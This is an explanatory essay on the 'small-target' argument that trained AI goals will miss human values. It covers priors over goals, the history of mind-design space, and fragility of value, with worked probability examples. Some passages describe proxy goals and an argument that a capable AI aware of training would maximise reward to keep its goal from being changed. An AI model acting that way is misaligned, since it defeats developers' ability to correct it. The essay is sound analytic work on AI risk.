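# The small-target argument about AI goals, and how training changes the odds

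## What the small-target argument claims and what a prior over goals is

Proponents of the small-target argument in AI safety say that training will probably give a very capable AI a goal humans could not live with, because the goals humans could live with make up a tiny fraction of all the goals an AI could have. They expect this outcome to be catastrophic, since an AI far more capable than humans could reshape the world to suit its goal. Versions of the argument go back to the 2000s. Its best-known recent advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Critics reply that training does not select goals at random, so the size of the fraction is weak evidence about which goal an AI will end up with.

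A *goal* here is whatever a system steers toward across many situations, finding another route when the first is blocked. It differs from the task a user types in. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents as systems that pursue goals that users often specify in ordinary language. The small-target argument instead concerns what the system would pursue if it became capable enough to ignore the user. *Goal space* is the set of all goals an AI could have, given a chosen way of describing goals. The *target* is the subset of those goals that humans would find acceptable for a very capable AI to pursue.

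### The argument, premise by premise

1. Goal space is vast.
2. The target is a tiny part of goal space.
3. Nothing in training steers an AI's goals strongly into the target.
4. Therefore training will probably miss the target.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Yudkowsky calculated in 2008 that a trillion bits could describe two to the trillionth power minds. Even Gyges, a firm critic of the argument, accepts in *Counting Arguments and AI* that a very intelligent system could want pretty much anything.

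The argument for premise 2 is that many goals resemble acceptable ones but still lead to terrible outcomes. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their site If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count almost all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and argue that the phrase has many readings, few of which give people a future they would choose.

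The argument depends mostly on premise 3, because premises 1 and 2 imply nothing about training by themselves. There are ten billion possible ten-digit telephone numbers, yet a caller with an address book reaches the right one nearly every time. To explain how training could differ from the address book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe, on If Anyone Builds It, an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI may have come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks from its owner or bright colours, and most likely some mixture of such things. Each of these motives produces a red barn, so a training process that checks only the barn cannot tell them apart. They are *proxy goals*, which agree with the intended goal in training but can diverge from it elsewhere.

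*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* takes premise 3 to its extreme. It argues that a sufficiently capable agent would recognize that it was in training and collect the maximum reward whatever its long-run goal, because doing so would protect that goal from being changed. All such agents would behave identically in training, so training would put "zero optimization pressure" on their goals. Even if every step is correct, it doesn't follow that the goals would be random. If reward does not discriminate between goals, something else still determines which goal a network has, such as what it learned before it became so capable or which goals a network represents most easily. These factors could make some goals much more likely than others.

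Gyges attacks the premise differently, by comparing the whole argument to a creationist one. Creationists calculate the odds of a working protein assembling itself from scratch, find them hopelessly low, and conclude that evolution could not have produced it. They leave out that evolution proceeds in steps and keeps what works. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar, so evolution can quite easily reach a green one from a red one, even though a green one is unlikely to arise from nothing. Gyges therefore considers the number of possibilities irrelevant as long as a search can reach the target through successive improvements. This is a sound reply to anyone who rests the conclusion on premises 1 and 2. It is weaker against the barn example, because such a search needs a signal of which changes are improvements, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that performance in training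 provides one for goals.

Proponents state the conclusion in a weaker and a stronger form. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity could hit the target in principle, but that "rushing to build superintelligence as quickly as possible" is unlikely to do it. Gyges quotes a stronger statement from proponents, that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". The weaker version depends on facts about present methods and could change with them. The stronger version is meant to hold for any training method, so it drops the only premise that connects the size of the target to what developers do.

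### How developers make a language model

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models, which are neural networks made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a *parameter* or *weight*. 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks* compares the parameters to dials on a very big machine, whose settings entirely determine how the model behaves. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. *A Full Description of an LLM*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses this model as a worked example because Meta published both the design and the final parameter values.

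The engineers choose the network's arrangement and fill its parameters with random numbers. Gyges notes that an untrained network outputs either nothing or noise. Next, in *pretraining*, a program cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and feeds them to the network. The network gives every token in its vocabulary (128,256 tokens for Llama) a probability of coming next, and the program compares this forecast with the token that actually follows. A number called the *loss* measures how bad the forecast was. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true token.

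*Gradient descent* then adjusts the parameters. For each parameter, the program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the parameter a little in the helpful direction. If θ stands for the whole list of parameters, L for the loss and η for a small step size, one update is

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where ∇L is the list of slopes, one per parameter. For Llama, Meta repeated this over 15.6 trillion tokens, at a cost of roughly 38 septillion (3.8 × 10²⁵) arithmetical operations. No engineer decided what any of the 405 billion numbers should mean.

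Pretraining uses text written overwhelmingly by people, much of it from the internet, and produces a *base model* that can continue almost any kind of text. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant or an agent by *post-training*. Bengio and colleagues describe several forms of it. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model trains further on a chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a medical application. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates outputs, a procedure scores them, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The "reward" is this score, not something given to the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores reflect which outputs people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits tasks such as mathematics and programming, where correctness can serve as the score. Developers typically alternate between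 these techniques and tests until the model meets their specifications.

No one writes a goal into the model at any point in this sequence. Pretraining favours accurate prediction and post-training favours outputs that score well. Whatever the finished system steers toward is a by-product of the parameter values that achieved those things. Yudkowsky and Soares say that modern AIs are grown rather than crafted. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from If Anyone Builds It, they conclude that a grown AI will probably steer toward something weird that looks pointless to humans, and that human extinction would be a side effect. Critics stress how much of the same sequence consists of human writing and human judgement.

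### Measure and prior

Premise 2 is that the target is a "tiny part" of goal space. If there were a finite list of goals, we could count them. But real goals vary continuously, so we need a *measure*, which is a rule that assigns a size to each region of a space. Without a measure, "most goals" has no meaning, and different measures give different answers. Suppose that goals differ only in the weight *w*, between 0 and 1, that an AI gives to human welfare, and that people would accept any goal with *w* of at least 0.9. If equal intervals of *w* count as equal in size, the target fills 10% of the space. If equal intervals of the square of *w* count as equal in size instead, the same acceptable goals run from 0.81 to 1 and fill 19% of the space.

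The choice of measure matters in realistic cases too. An engineer who tried to describe an acceptable goal by listing every human desire with its proper weight could go wrong in an enormous number of ways. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a goal could instead refer to humans indirectly, as "the stuff that those creatures are trying to do". That description is far shorter, so the target would be larger than the list suggests on a measure that gives more room to goals with short descriptions. They still regard the target as out of reach for current methods, because an AI would have to acquire the right notions of "humanity" and "trying to do".

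The *goal prior* is the probability distribution over the goals that a given training process produces, whereas a measure describes only the space of goals. If a company ran the same training recipe thousands of times, with new random initial parameters and a new ordering of the data each time, the proportion of finished models whose goals fell in a given region of goal space would be that region's prior probability. It is called a prior because it gives the odds before anyone has examined a particular model. Thousands of runs at the largest scale would be too expensive, so claims about the goal prior of a leading system rest on smaller experiments, theory and judgement.

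The chance that training hits the target is the prior probability summed over the target. With *p(g)* for the prior probability of goal *g*, and *T* for the target,

P(hit) = Σ p(g), taken over every g in T.

If goal space contains *N* goals and the prior is uniform, each goal has probability 1/*N*. The probability of an acceptable goal is then the number of acceptable goals divided by *N*, which is the target's share of the space. Under any other prior, this probability equals the target's share only by coincidence. Anyone who infers a "tiny chance" directly from a "tiny fraction" has therefore assumed a uniform prior, perhaps through the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when nothing is known to favour one. In a continuous space, whether a prior is uniform also depends on the choice of measure. For example, a prior that is uniform in *w* is not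 uniform in the square of *w*.

### A space of a million goals

Suppose a goal space contains 1,000,000 goals, of which 10 are acceptable. A uniform draw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of selecting an acceptable goal. Suppose instead that training spreads half its probability evenly over a cluster of 100 goals and the other half evenly over the remaining 999,900. Each goal in the cluster then has a probability of 0.5%. If the cluster includes all 10 acceptable goals, training has a 5% chance of producing one of them. If it includes none of them, the chance is about 1 in 200,000, half that of a uniform draw.

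| How training distributes probability | Probability of each acceptable goal | Chance of an acceptable goal |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 1,000,000 goals | 0.0001% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Half on a cluster of 100 that includes the 10 | 0.5% | 1 in 20 |
| Half on a cluster of 100 that excludes the 10 | about 0.00005% | about 1 in 200,000 |

The favourable cluster improves the odds by a factor of 5,000 over uniform chance, but training still fails nineteen times out of twenty. An even chance would require a factor of 50,000, which means putting half of the probability on the ten acceptable goals. So even if a critic is right that the uniform prior is wildly wrong, a proponent can still be right that training will probably miss.

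### Size, spread and peak

In the later dispute, people often conflate three questions that are separate in the example: how large the target is, how training spreads probability over possible goals, and which goals are most probable.

The size of the target depends on what people would accept and on the measure, and one can argue about it without knowing anything about neural networks. How much it matters in practice depends on the other two answers. If 20 goals were acceptable instead of 10, a uniform draw would still succeed only once in 50,000 times, whereas a draw from a cluster of 100 goals that contained all 20 would succeed 10% of the time.

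How widely the prior spreads over goals depends on training, so evidence can bear on it. A learning process has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well, and a strong bias concentrates the prior on few goals. Gyges's objection that developers do not draw minds at random counts against a flat prior, but it does not establish which goals receive the extra probability. The bottom row of the table shows how concentration can make matters worse.

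On the location of the peak, Gyges argues that training objectives come from human data and human concerns, so a system that learned from them should pick up a good deal about human values. Gyges also concedes that many values concerning humans are bad for humans, and gives the example of negative utilitarianism, the view that what matters is reducing suffering, which some philosophers think would favour ending all life. The goals in a cluster of 100 could all be about people and include none of the 10 that people would accept. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even barely missing the target would probably be catastrophic. Neither a measure nor a prior shows whether a peak "near" human values is good enough, because that also requires a notion of distance between goals and an account of how quickly outcomes worsen as that distance grows.

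## 1984 to 2008: the space of possible minds

Researchers were treating minds as points in a space well before anyone made the small-target argument. In 1984 Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and computer scientist, published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", which Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman pointed out that infants differ from adults and chimpanzees from mice, and that two identical computers can differ greatly if they run different programs. He rejected the idea of one major boundary between things with minds and things without. He thought the space had many internal divisions and expected it to have many extremes rather than two.

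Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, describes two levels of work in Sloman's plan to chart these divisions. Researchers would first survey what different minds can do, then look for the kinds of software mechanism that could explain those abilities. Sloman offered about fifteen distinctions to start with, including whether a system can model others and whether anyone can reprogram it. A few concern goals, such as whether a system has only motives or also has motives about its motives.

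None of this work estimates how likely any kind of mind is. Sloman's chart, for example, lists kinds of possible minds without their frequencies. Sloman later paired the space of designs with a space of "niches", or sets of requirements a design might have to meet, and expected comparisons between designs to reveal trade-offs rather than one right architecture. Decades later, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan was still using the phrase "space of possible minds" in this way. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) asks how consciousness is distributed through the space, and treats the structure of the space as something yet to be understood.

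### How humanity became a dot

Eliezer Yudkowsky worried instead that futurists kept attributing human traits to machines. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a design for a benevolent AI written for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), he tried to separate those traits from the properties of "minds in general". In one of his examples, a human who is punched on the nose clenches their fists without deciding to. A young AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time, because hitting back is a surprisingly hard idea to invent from nothing.

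Yudkowsky added that an AI would probably not have to invent it, since the AI would already have read archives of the Internet and found thousands of hints that humans punch back. So as early as 2001, he expected AIs to learn from human text. But in this passage the AI only learns about people from the text, and its goals are up to its designers.

The map appears in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted and Oxford University Press published in 2008. He begins with evidence that people humanize machines even when they know better. Justin Barrett and Frank Keil told subjects stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. The subjects still strongly anthropomorphized it when they answered questions about the stories or retold them, though less than another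 group did with stories about God.

He then explains why humans resemble each other so closely. If a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and each occurs independently in half the population, only one organism in 1,024 has all ten. Evolution cannot build a complex adaptation from genes that so rarely occur together, so complex adaptations have to be universal within a sexually reproducing species. AI designs have no similar constraint, and he writes that any two of them might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

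The 2006 map shows all humans as a tiny circle in one corner, inside a slightly larger circle for all biological life. The rest of the map is minds-in-general. Yudkowsky redrew it for *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, a blog post of 25 June 2008. In the new version, humanity is a dot inside an ellipse of "transhuman" minds, which are smarter than humans but still recognizably people. The ellipse sits inside a region of posthuman minds, meaning whatever the transhuman ones might grow into, and that region sits inside a sphere containing every other possible mind. The sphere is part of a larger space of *optimization processes*, systems that steer toward particular outcomes. Natural selection is in this larger space but outside the sphere, because it produces complex designs without being a mind.

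The diagram, which Quintin Pope criticized in 2023, has no scale. Its areas are meant to convey variety, and Yudkowsky did not base them on any measure. Some readers challenged him in the comments under *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*. Phil Goetz agreed that the space was very large but rejected the evidence for it. The post opens with ATP synthase, a molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria, as a sign of how much life on Earth has in common. Goetz replied that things can share parts without being alike, since every English document contains the word "the" but *Hamlet* has little in common with a restaurant menu. Another reader asked whether humans could produce all possible AIs. That question is more important for the small-target argument, because the size of the whole space matters little if human developers can reach only one part of it.

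### Two to the trillionth power

In the same post, Yudkowsky restricts attention to minds whose makeup can be specified in a trillion bits or less, which is about 125 gigabytes. Each bit has two possible values, so there are about 2 to the power of a trillion such descriptions. Written out, that number has some 301 billion digits. It is an upper limit, since many strings of bits describe nothing that anyone would call a mind. A claim about all these minds, Yudkowsky says, has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. A claim that at least one such mind exists has the same number of chances to be true. The following day he put the two kinds of claim in logical form in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*:

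All minds m: X(m)

Exists mind m: X(m)

"Chances" is a loose word here. Some universal claims survive any number of cases because they are true by definition: no mind in this set takes more than a trillion bits to specify. But suppose that each of *N* minds independently has a small probability *q* of lacking some property P. The probability that every one of them has P is then

(1 − q)^N ≈ e^(−qN)

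Let *q* be as small as one in 10^1000. Since *N* has 301 billion digits, dividing it by 10^1000 removes only a thousand of them. The product *qN* is still enormous, so the probability that all the minds have P is practically zero. Some mind almost certainly lacks P, even though a random pick from the set would find one only about once in 10^1000 attempts. The larger the space, the rarer such minds can be with at least one still almost certain to exist. A bigger exponent therefore strengthens the claim that some mind lacks P, but it is not evidence of how common such minds are.

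We learn even less from it about training. The prior probability that training produces a mind without P can be anything from 0 to 1. Depending on the training recipe, a million runs might produce no minds without P, or only minds without P.

Yudkowsky's own example in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* shows that a mind can be possible without being likely. In the example, a transistor in some mind outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts a persuasive argument. An engineer could build a near-copy with a trapdoor under the transistor, from which a little grey man climbs out at the right moment and sets the output to −3 volts. The copy breaks no law of physics, so no argument can persuade every possible mind. But nobody would expect to find the grey man in a system unless they had built it to contain him.

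Yudkowsky needed only one such mind as a counterexample. He was answering people who hoped that any sufficiently advanced AI would work out the true morality for itself, so that nobody had to program it. One commenter suggested a middle way, in which programmers would give an AI a lot of knowledge about what humans think is right and let it figure out who is correct. Yudkowsky replied by asking what code would run while the AI made that judgement, and where that code had come from. You can't answer those questions by counting possible minds, because they are about what causes an AI to judge as it does.

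A later version of the count is more explicit about its limits. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry on a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI alignment, makes the same argument with a billion binary design choices instead of a trillion bits. That gives at least 2 to the power of a billion designs, a number with about 301 million digits. But the entry adds that people can still think about properties that most mind designs might have. It also suggests that, because the space is so large, someone might find an unusual design that lacks an unwelcome property even if most designs have it.

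### From possible minds to the difficulty of choosing one

In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky defines an optimization process as a system that "hits small targets in large search spaces", and his example of such a target is a Toyota Corolla. Only an infinitesimal fraction of the ways to arrange a Corolla's atoms would make a working car. Assembling one at random would take many times the age of the universe, yet Toyota's factories make Corollas every day. The size of the target shows how much selection a designer has to do, not how likely the designer is to fail.

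One can measure how much selection a target requires by counting how many times a process must halve the options before only the target is left. In the earlier example, narrowing a million goals to the ten acceptable ones takes about 17 halvings. Spelling a given four-letter word correctly takes about 19, because there are 456,976 possible strings of four letters. So hitting a target that makes up one in 100,000 of the options is hard only for someone who doesn't know where the target is or has no reliable way of selecting it.

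Yudkowsky locates the difficulty in this lack of knowledge. He notes that no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will compute, but engineers can make chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. He argues that people must likewise choose "into existence" one particular AI system that they have grounds to believe will have good effects, rather than predict what AIs in general will do. He fears a disaster in which researchers accumulate working algorithms without understanding why they work, and believe without good evidence that the result is friendly. He compares them to alchemists and to early researchers who expected a neural network to be intelligent because it was trained by backpropagation, the method for calculating the slopes in gradient descent. This part of the argument rests on the limits of human knowledge, so it would be just as strong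 if the space of possible minds were far smaller.

The Singularity Institute's short public summary, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010), has the same emphasis. It describes the challenge as "reaching into the enormous design space of possible minds" to find one that would want to be friendly. "Enormous" suggests that this will be hard, but the summary gives no probability of success.

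They do make claims about frequency elsewhere. They write that most utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes by how much an agent wants them) should be stable when an agent reflects on them. Their example is Gandhi, who does not want people killed and so would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill them. An agent with almost any other goal has a similar reason to protect it. This reasoning applies to goals one at a time, so it doesn't require a count of minds. They also write that most random changes to human values would be for the worse. That may well be true, but the same list of ideas includes an AI that learns human values by observing people, asking them questions and scanning their brains. How much better such learning would do than random changes is a separate question.

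### Minds as whole numbers

Yampolskiy made the most systematic attempt to describe the space mathematically. He treats a mind as a program that shows intelligence when it runs in a suitable body, real or simulated. Every program is a string of binary digits, and every such string represents a whole number, so each mind has its own number. Minds are therefore *countable*, meaning that one could in principle arrange them in a numbered list.

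There are infinitely many possible minds. A mind whose favourite number is N can be copied and the copy's favourite number changed to N + 1, and this can be repeated forever. Yampolskiy's alternative proof adds a delay after every computational step, which is one nanosecond for the first mind, two for the second, and so on. He also describes a procedure that would generate every mind in turn by taking each whole number, checking whether it encodes a mind, and keeping it if so. No general method can settle such questions about arbitrary programs, so Yampolskiy proposes stopping the check after some arbitrary time.

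If there are infinitely many minds, a uniform draw from all of them is impossible. The probabilities must add up to 1, but they add up to zero if each mind has probability zero, and to infinity if each has the same positive probability, however small. Comparing the number of minds with acceptable goals to the number with unacceptable goals does not help either. If even one mind with acceptable goals exists, changing its favourite number yields infinitely many more, and the same is true of minds with unacceptable goals. Each group can be matched one-to-one with the whole numbers, so in this sense they are equally large.

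One could instead calculate the share of acceptable minds among the first thousand on the list, then the first million, and so on, but the value it settles at would depend on the order of the list. If acceptable and unacceptable minds alternate, the share settles at one half. With the same minds reordered so that nine unacceptable ones follow each acceptable one, it settles at one tenth. Yampolskiy's list is in numerical order, which depends on how one encodes programs as numbers.

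Ivan Havel's more geometric proposal, which Yampolskiy quotes, has a related difficulty. Havel gives every ability its own axis, so each intelligence is a point in a space of many dimensions. But he allows axes on which only "weaker" and "stronger" have meaning. Stretching part of such an axis keeps the minds along it in the same order but changes the volume of every region that the stretched part crosses.

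Yampolskiy seems to recognize that the frequencies of different kinds of minds are an open problem. He proposes a new field, "intellectology", whose tasks would include studying how minds are distributed across the space and how evolution and design choices affect their density. In the same passage he expects the field to highlight the "inhumanity of most possible minds", but "most" is a conjecture, since he leaves the densities for others to study. He also observes that the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived are a tiny subset of an infinite landscape, which is true of any finite collection of minds, including every AI that anyone will ever build.

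### Did the early writers assume a uniform draw?

Gyges says that people who argue from the number of possible minds treat a directed search as a random one. *Antiprediction*, a wiki entry by Nesov, Yudkowsky and colleagues, gives this charge some support. It recommends dividing probability equally among many possibilities, as the principle of indifference does. An "antiprediction" is a claim that sounds startling but follows from such a division. The term was in use by December 2008, when it appeared in the title of the post *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. Anyone who divides probability equally across the 2008 diagram will conclude that an AI is very unlikely to land near the human dot.

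Their own example, a process that might take anywhere from nanoseconds to centuries, shows how much depends on the choice of measure. If the upper limit is one century and probability is spread evenly over a logarithmic scale, there is nearly a 50% chance that the process takes less than a second. If probability is spread evenly over ordinary time, the chance is about one in three billion. Nesov and colleagues specify the logarithmic scale, but the diagram of minds has no specified measure.

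Yet Yudkowsky's main texts of 2006 and 2008 mostly argue against drawing conclusions from the space as a whole. The stated moral of the 2008 post is to resist generalizing over all possible minds and to ask what a particular mind's makeup would cause. The 2006 chapter criticizes what he calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, which is to infer that an AI will do something because it could. One of his examples is the argument that people should not build AI because a powerful one could wipe out humanity. He says this argument gives no reason to think that the AI would decide to. He does make a pessimistic forecast in the chapter, but he does not derive it from the number of possible minds. He thinks it more likely that the problem of friendly AI is solvable and nobody will get around to solving it in time than that it is humanly impossible.

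On balance, the charge applies more to a common way of using the diagram than to the argument Yudkowsky was making when he drew it. He still needed something to replace the assumption of a uniform draw, because an AI that nobody knows how to aim could turn out well for reasons nobody planned. His substitute was a warning against inventing reasons why a "fully generic" optimization process would be friendly, supported by the example of biologists who wrongly expected natural selection to produce kind outcomes. That example is good evidence against assuming friendliness by default, but weaker evidence that unfriendliness is nearly certain, particularly for a process that differs from natural selection in what it selects for and what it learns from.

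Two to the trillionth power is an estimate of how many minds are possible. Even if each were equally likely, calculating the odds of getting one that people could live with would also require an estimate of how many such minds there are. In 2009, Yudkowsky argued that this second number is very small compared with the total because human value is fragile.

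## 2009 to 2013: fragile values and a target that shrinks with every dimension

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (January 2009) argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morality in detail. He was happy to imagine a future unlike the present, even a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he could not understand, but he thought that even this would come about only if some agent valued it and worked to create it.

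Yudkowsky argues that human values have many parts, and that losing certain single parts would ruin the whole. In his best-known example, he imagines a mind that has almost all of human morality but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Once it has found the best possible experience, this mind might replay it until the end of time. Most people would regard the future it creates as close to worthless.

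Yudkowsky gives two more examples. A mind might want the feelings that humans enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything, so that it feels it has helped a friend when it has helped nobody. Another might make real discoveries with nobody conscious there to enjoy them, although he admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. He claims only that more than one omission would be as bad as these, not that every omission would be.

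The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) divides the idea into two theses. *Complexity of value* is the claim that even idealized human preferences have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that the shortest program that specifies them is long. *Fragility of value* is the claim that a goal system that is 90% right does not deliver 90% of the value. The small-target argument needs both theses, because a rough copy of human values would be good enough if they were complex but robust, and a programmer could write them down exactly if they were fragile but simple, like the goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible.

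### Would a mind without boredom repeat itself?

Yudkowsky expected some readers to object that boredom is useful, so any successful mind would have it. He answers with the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. An agent that doesn't know which option is best has to try several, but each trial uses time it could have spent on the best one found so far. If an agent samples a thousand experiences for a day each and then repeats its favourite for a million years, exploration takes up less than 0.0003% of its time. Humans still want novelty after it has stopped helping them find better options, which Yudkowsky regards as a quirk of human evolution.

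Some readers disagreed. When LessWrong announced Yudkowsky's 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, one commenter replied that purely instrumental boredom would also prevent a tedious future. The commenter's example was learning how to expand through a galaxy, which would take a very long time because the experiments are so large. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, the comment thread on the 2009 essay, another reader asked how an AI that had mastered fusion and learned to dismantle planets could possibly be dull.

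These objections weaken the prediction of a universe where nothing new ever happens, but the variety they describe is in the engineering. An AI might invent a thousand kinds of spacecraft and use them all to supply the same repeated experience or to make paperclips. Whether such a future has "almost nothing of worth" depends on how much people value ingenuity that nobody enjoys, not on how AIs explore.

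### Why an optimizer neglects what its goal omits

An AI whose goal omits novelty would usually reduce novelty rather than leave it alone. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a robot maximizes a goal that includes only some of them. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that its goal omits ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could still reduce that attribute to increase one that the goal includes.

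Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each gets a score of zero or more, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, so the best total is 20, with a score of 5 on each. If the system maximizes only revenue and engagement, it will raise those two to about 7.1 each and push diversity and well-being to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

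The system has wiped out half of what its designers care about, yet they still have 71% of the best total because the example adds the scores. If it multiplied them instead, the best outcome would be 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 and the system would deliver zero. Yudkowsky's examples work like the product, since no amount of pleasure compensates for a complete lack of novelty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimizing any incomplete goal makes people arbitrarily worse off if two conditions hold. The omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and no attribute may be able to grow or fall without limit while people's overall utility stays above a fixed level.

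### The target's share of goal space

*Value is Fragile* contains no calculation, but a simple one shows how fragile values could make a target tiny. Suppose that a goal has *d* features that matter to people, and that people can accept the goal only if every feature falls within a fraction *t* of its range. If the features are independent and goals spread evenly over each range, the target's share of goal space is

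t × t × … × t = t^d

| Number of features | Share when t = 0.9 | Share when t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 35% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | about 3 in 100,000 | about 8 in 10^31 |

Even if each feature only has to fall within nine tenths of its range, nearly every goal fails on at least one when there are 100 features. For half of all goals to pass, *t* would have to be about 0.993. The same formula gives the chance of dialling a particular ten-digit telephone number at random. With *t* = 0.1 and *d* = 10, it is 0.1^10, or 1 in 10^10.

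The target also shrinks with every dimension if people limit a goal's total deviation from an ideal instead of checking each feature separately. The largest circle that fits inside a square covers 79% of it, and the largest ball that fits inside a cube fills 52%. The ball's share falls to about 0.25% in 10 dimensions and about 1 in 40 million in 20. This happens because each extra dimension adds to a typical point's distance from the centre, while the ball's radius stays the same. If the sides have length 1, the average squared distance from the centre in *d* dimensions is *d*/12, which exceeds the ball's squared radius of 1/4 when *d* is more than 3.

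These shares seem less daunting if we count halvings, as we did with the million goals. Narrowing all goals down to 3 in 100,000 takes about 15 halvings. Picking out one ten-digit telephone number takes about 33, and narrowing goals down to 8 in 10^31 takes 100. Each additional feature multiplies the target's share by *t*, but it adds only a fixed amount to the selection a designer must do, about 0.15 of a halving when *t* is 0.9. A hundred features therefore require ten times as much selection as ten.

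The calculation also requires many *critical* features, whose loss would ruin the whole. Yudkowsky's essay names three candidates. With *d* = 3 and *t* = 0.5, the target fills one eighth of the space. Complexity of value implies that a full description of human values is long, but most of it might concern details that people could do without. To reach an astronomically small share, a proponent has to argue that there are dozens of critical features, or that the acceptable range of each is very narrow.

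### The four assumptions behind the formula

The formula depends on which features are chosen. It also assumes that goals are spread evenly over each feature's range, that the features are independent, and that the requirement on each feature is all-or-nothing.

There is no natural list of features. The desire for novelty could count as one feature or as ten, such as desires for new places, new ideas and new company. If each of the ten must fall within nine tenths of its range, the share of goals with acceptable novelty drops from 90% to 35%, although nothing about any AI has changed. The choice of scale also matters, as it did for the single weight *w*, and extra dimensions magnify the effect. If people accept any weight of at least 0.1 on each of 100 features, the target fills about 3 in 100,000 of the space. On a scale of squared weights, each acceptable range runs from 0.01 to 1, and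 the target fills 0.99^100 of the space, or 37%. With a single feature, the same change of scale would raise the share only from 90% to 99%.

A list of the things people value may also be too short if it leaves out their relative weights. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study goals that include every attribute humans care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. They did so after Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, suggested that a proxy could respond to everything that matters and still be too simple. In their example, an AI that runs a restaurant cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it might still buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. The relative weights are therefore features too, which raises *d*.

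Goals also don't have to be spread evenly over each range. To calculate the chance that training hits the target, we have to replace *t* with the probability that training puts a feature in its acceptable range. With 100 independent features, training almost never succeeds if that probability is 0.5 for each feature, but it succeeds about 90% of the time if the probability is 0.999.

Some early statements skip this step. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* says that because human values are complex, a "random AGI" (an AI with general, human-like abilities) is highly unlikely to maximize them. MIRI similarly says that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. Both claims are plausible, but they are about randomly generated AIs. One reader of the 2009 essay made this point at the time, arguing that a claim about the "vast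 majority" of possible agents needs a measure that suits the process that produces them.

Yudkowsky seems to have agreed that the process matters. A comment in the same thread, apparently his, compares optimists to someone who expects a random lottery ticket to win, and describes the problem as "big space, small target, poor aim". Poor aim corresponds to premise 3. Another comment that appears to be his estimates the chances of particular features. An evolved alien species would have a high chance of something like pleasure and pain, a medium chance of human-style boredom and a low chance of a sense of humour. For a paperclip-making AI that arose from self-improving code or careless programming, the chance is medium for pleasure and pain and low for the other two. These are guesses, but they vary with the feature and its origin, whereas the formula uses a single *t*.

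Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic goals exist even among goals that pass very strict tests of similarity to human values, but they point out that finding the probability of such a goal would require a prior. They expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned with humanity.

### Features that move together

LessWrong's *Complexity of value* cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people want for their own sake as support for the idea that values have many parts. The items do not seem to reduce to one another as preferences, but they may still vary together among the goals that training produces. Tall people tend to be heavier, for example, even though height and weight do not reduce to each other.

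The target's share can be much larger when features are correlated. Suppose the 100 features form ten groups of ten, and the features in a group always succeed or fail together. There are then only ten separate chances to fail, and with *t* = 0.9 the target's share rises from about 3 in 100,000 to 35%. Now suppose the features are only partly correlated. If they follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, and a goal fails whenever any feature falls in its worst tenth, about 26% of goals pass, roughly ten thousand times the share for independent features. In 2023, it became a central question how many independent ways a trained AI's goals can vary.

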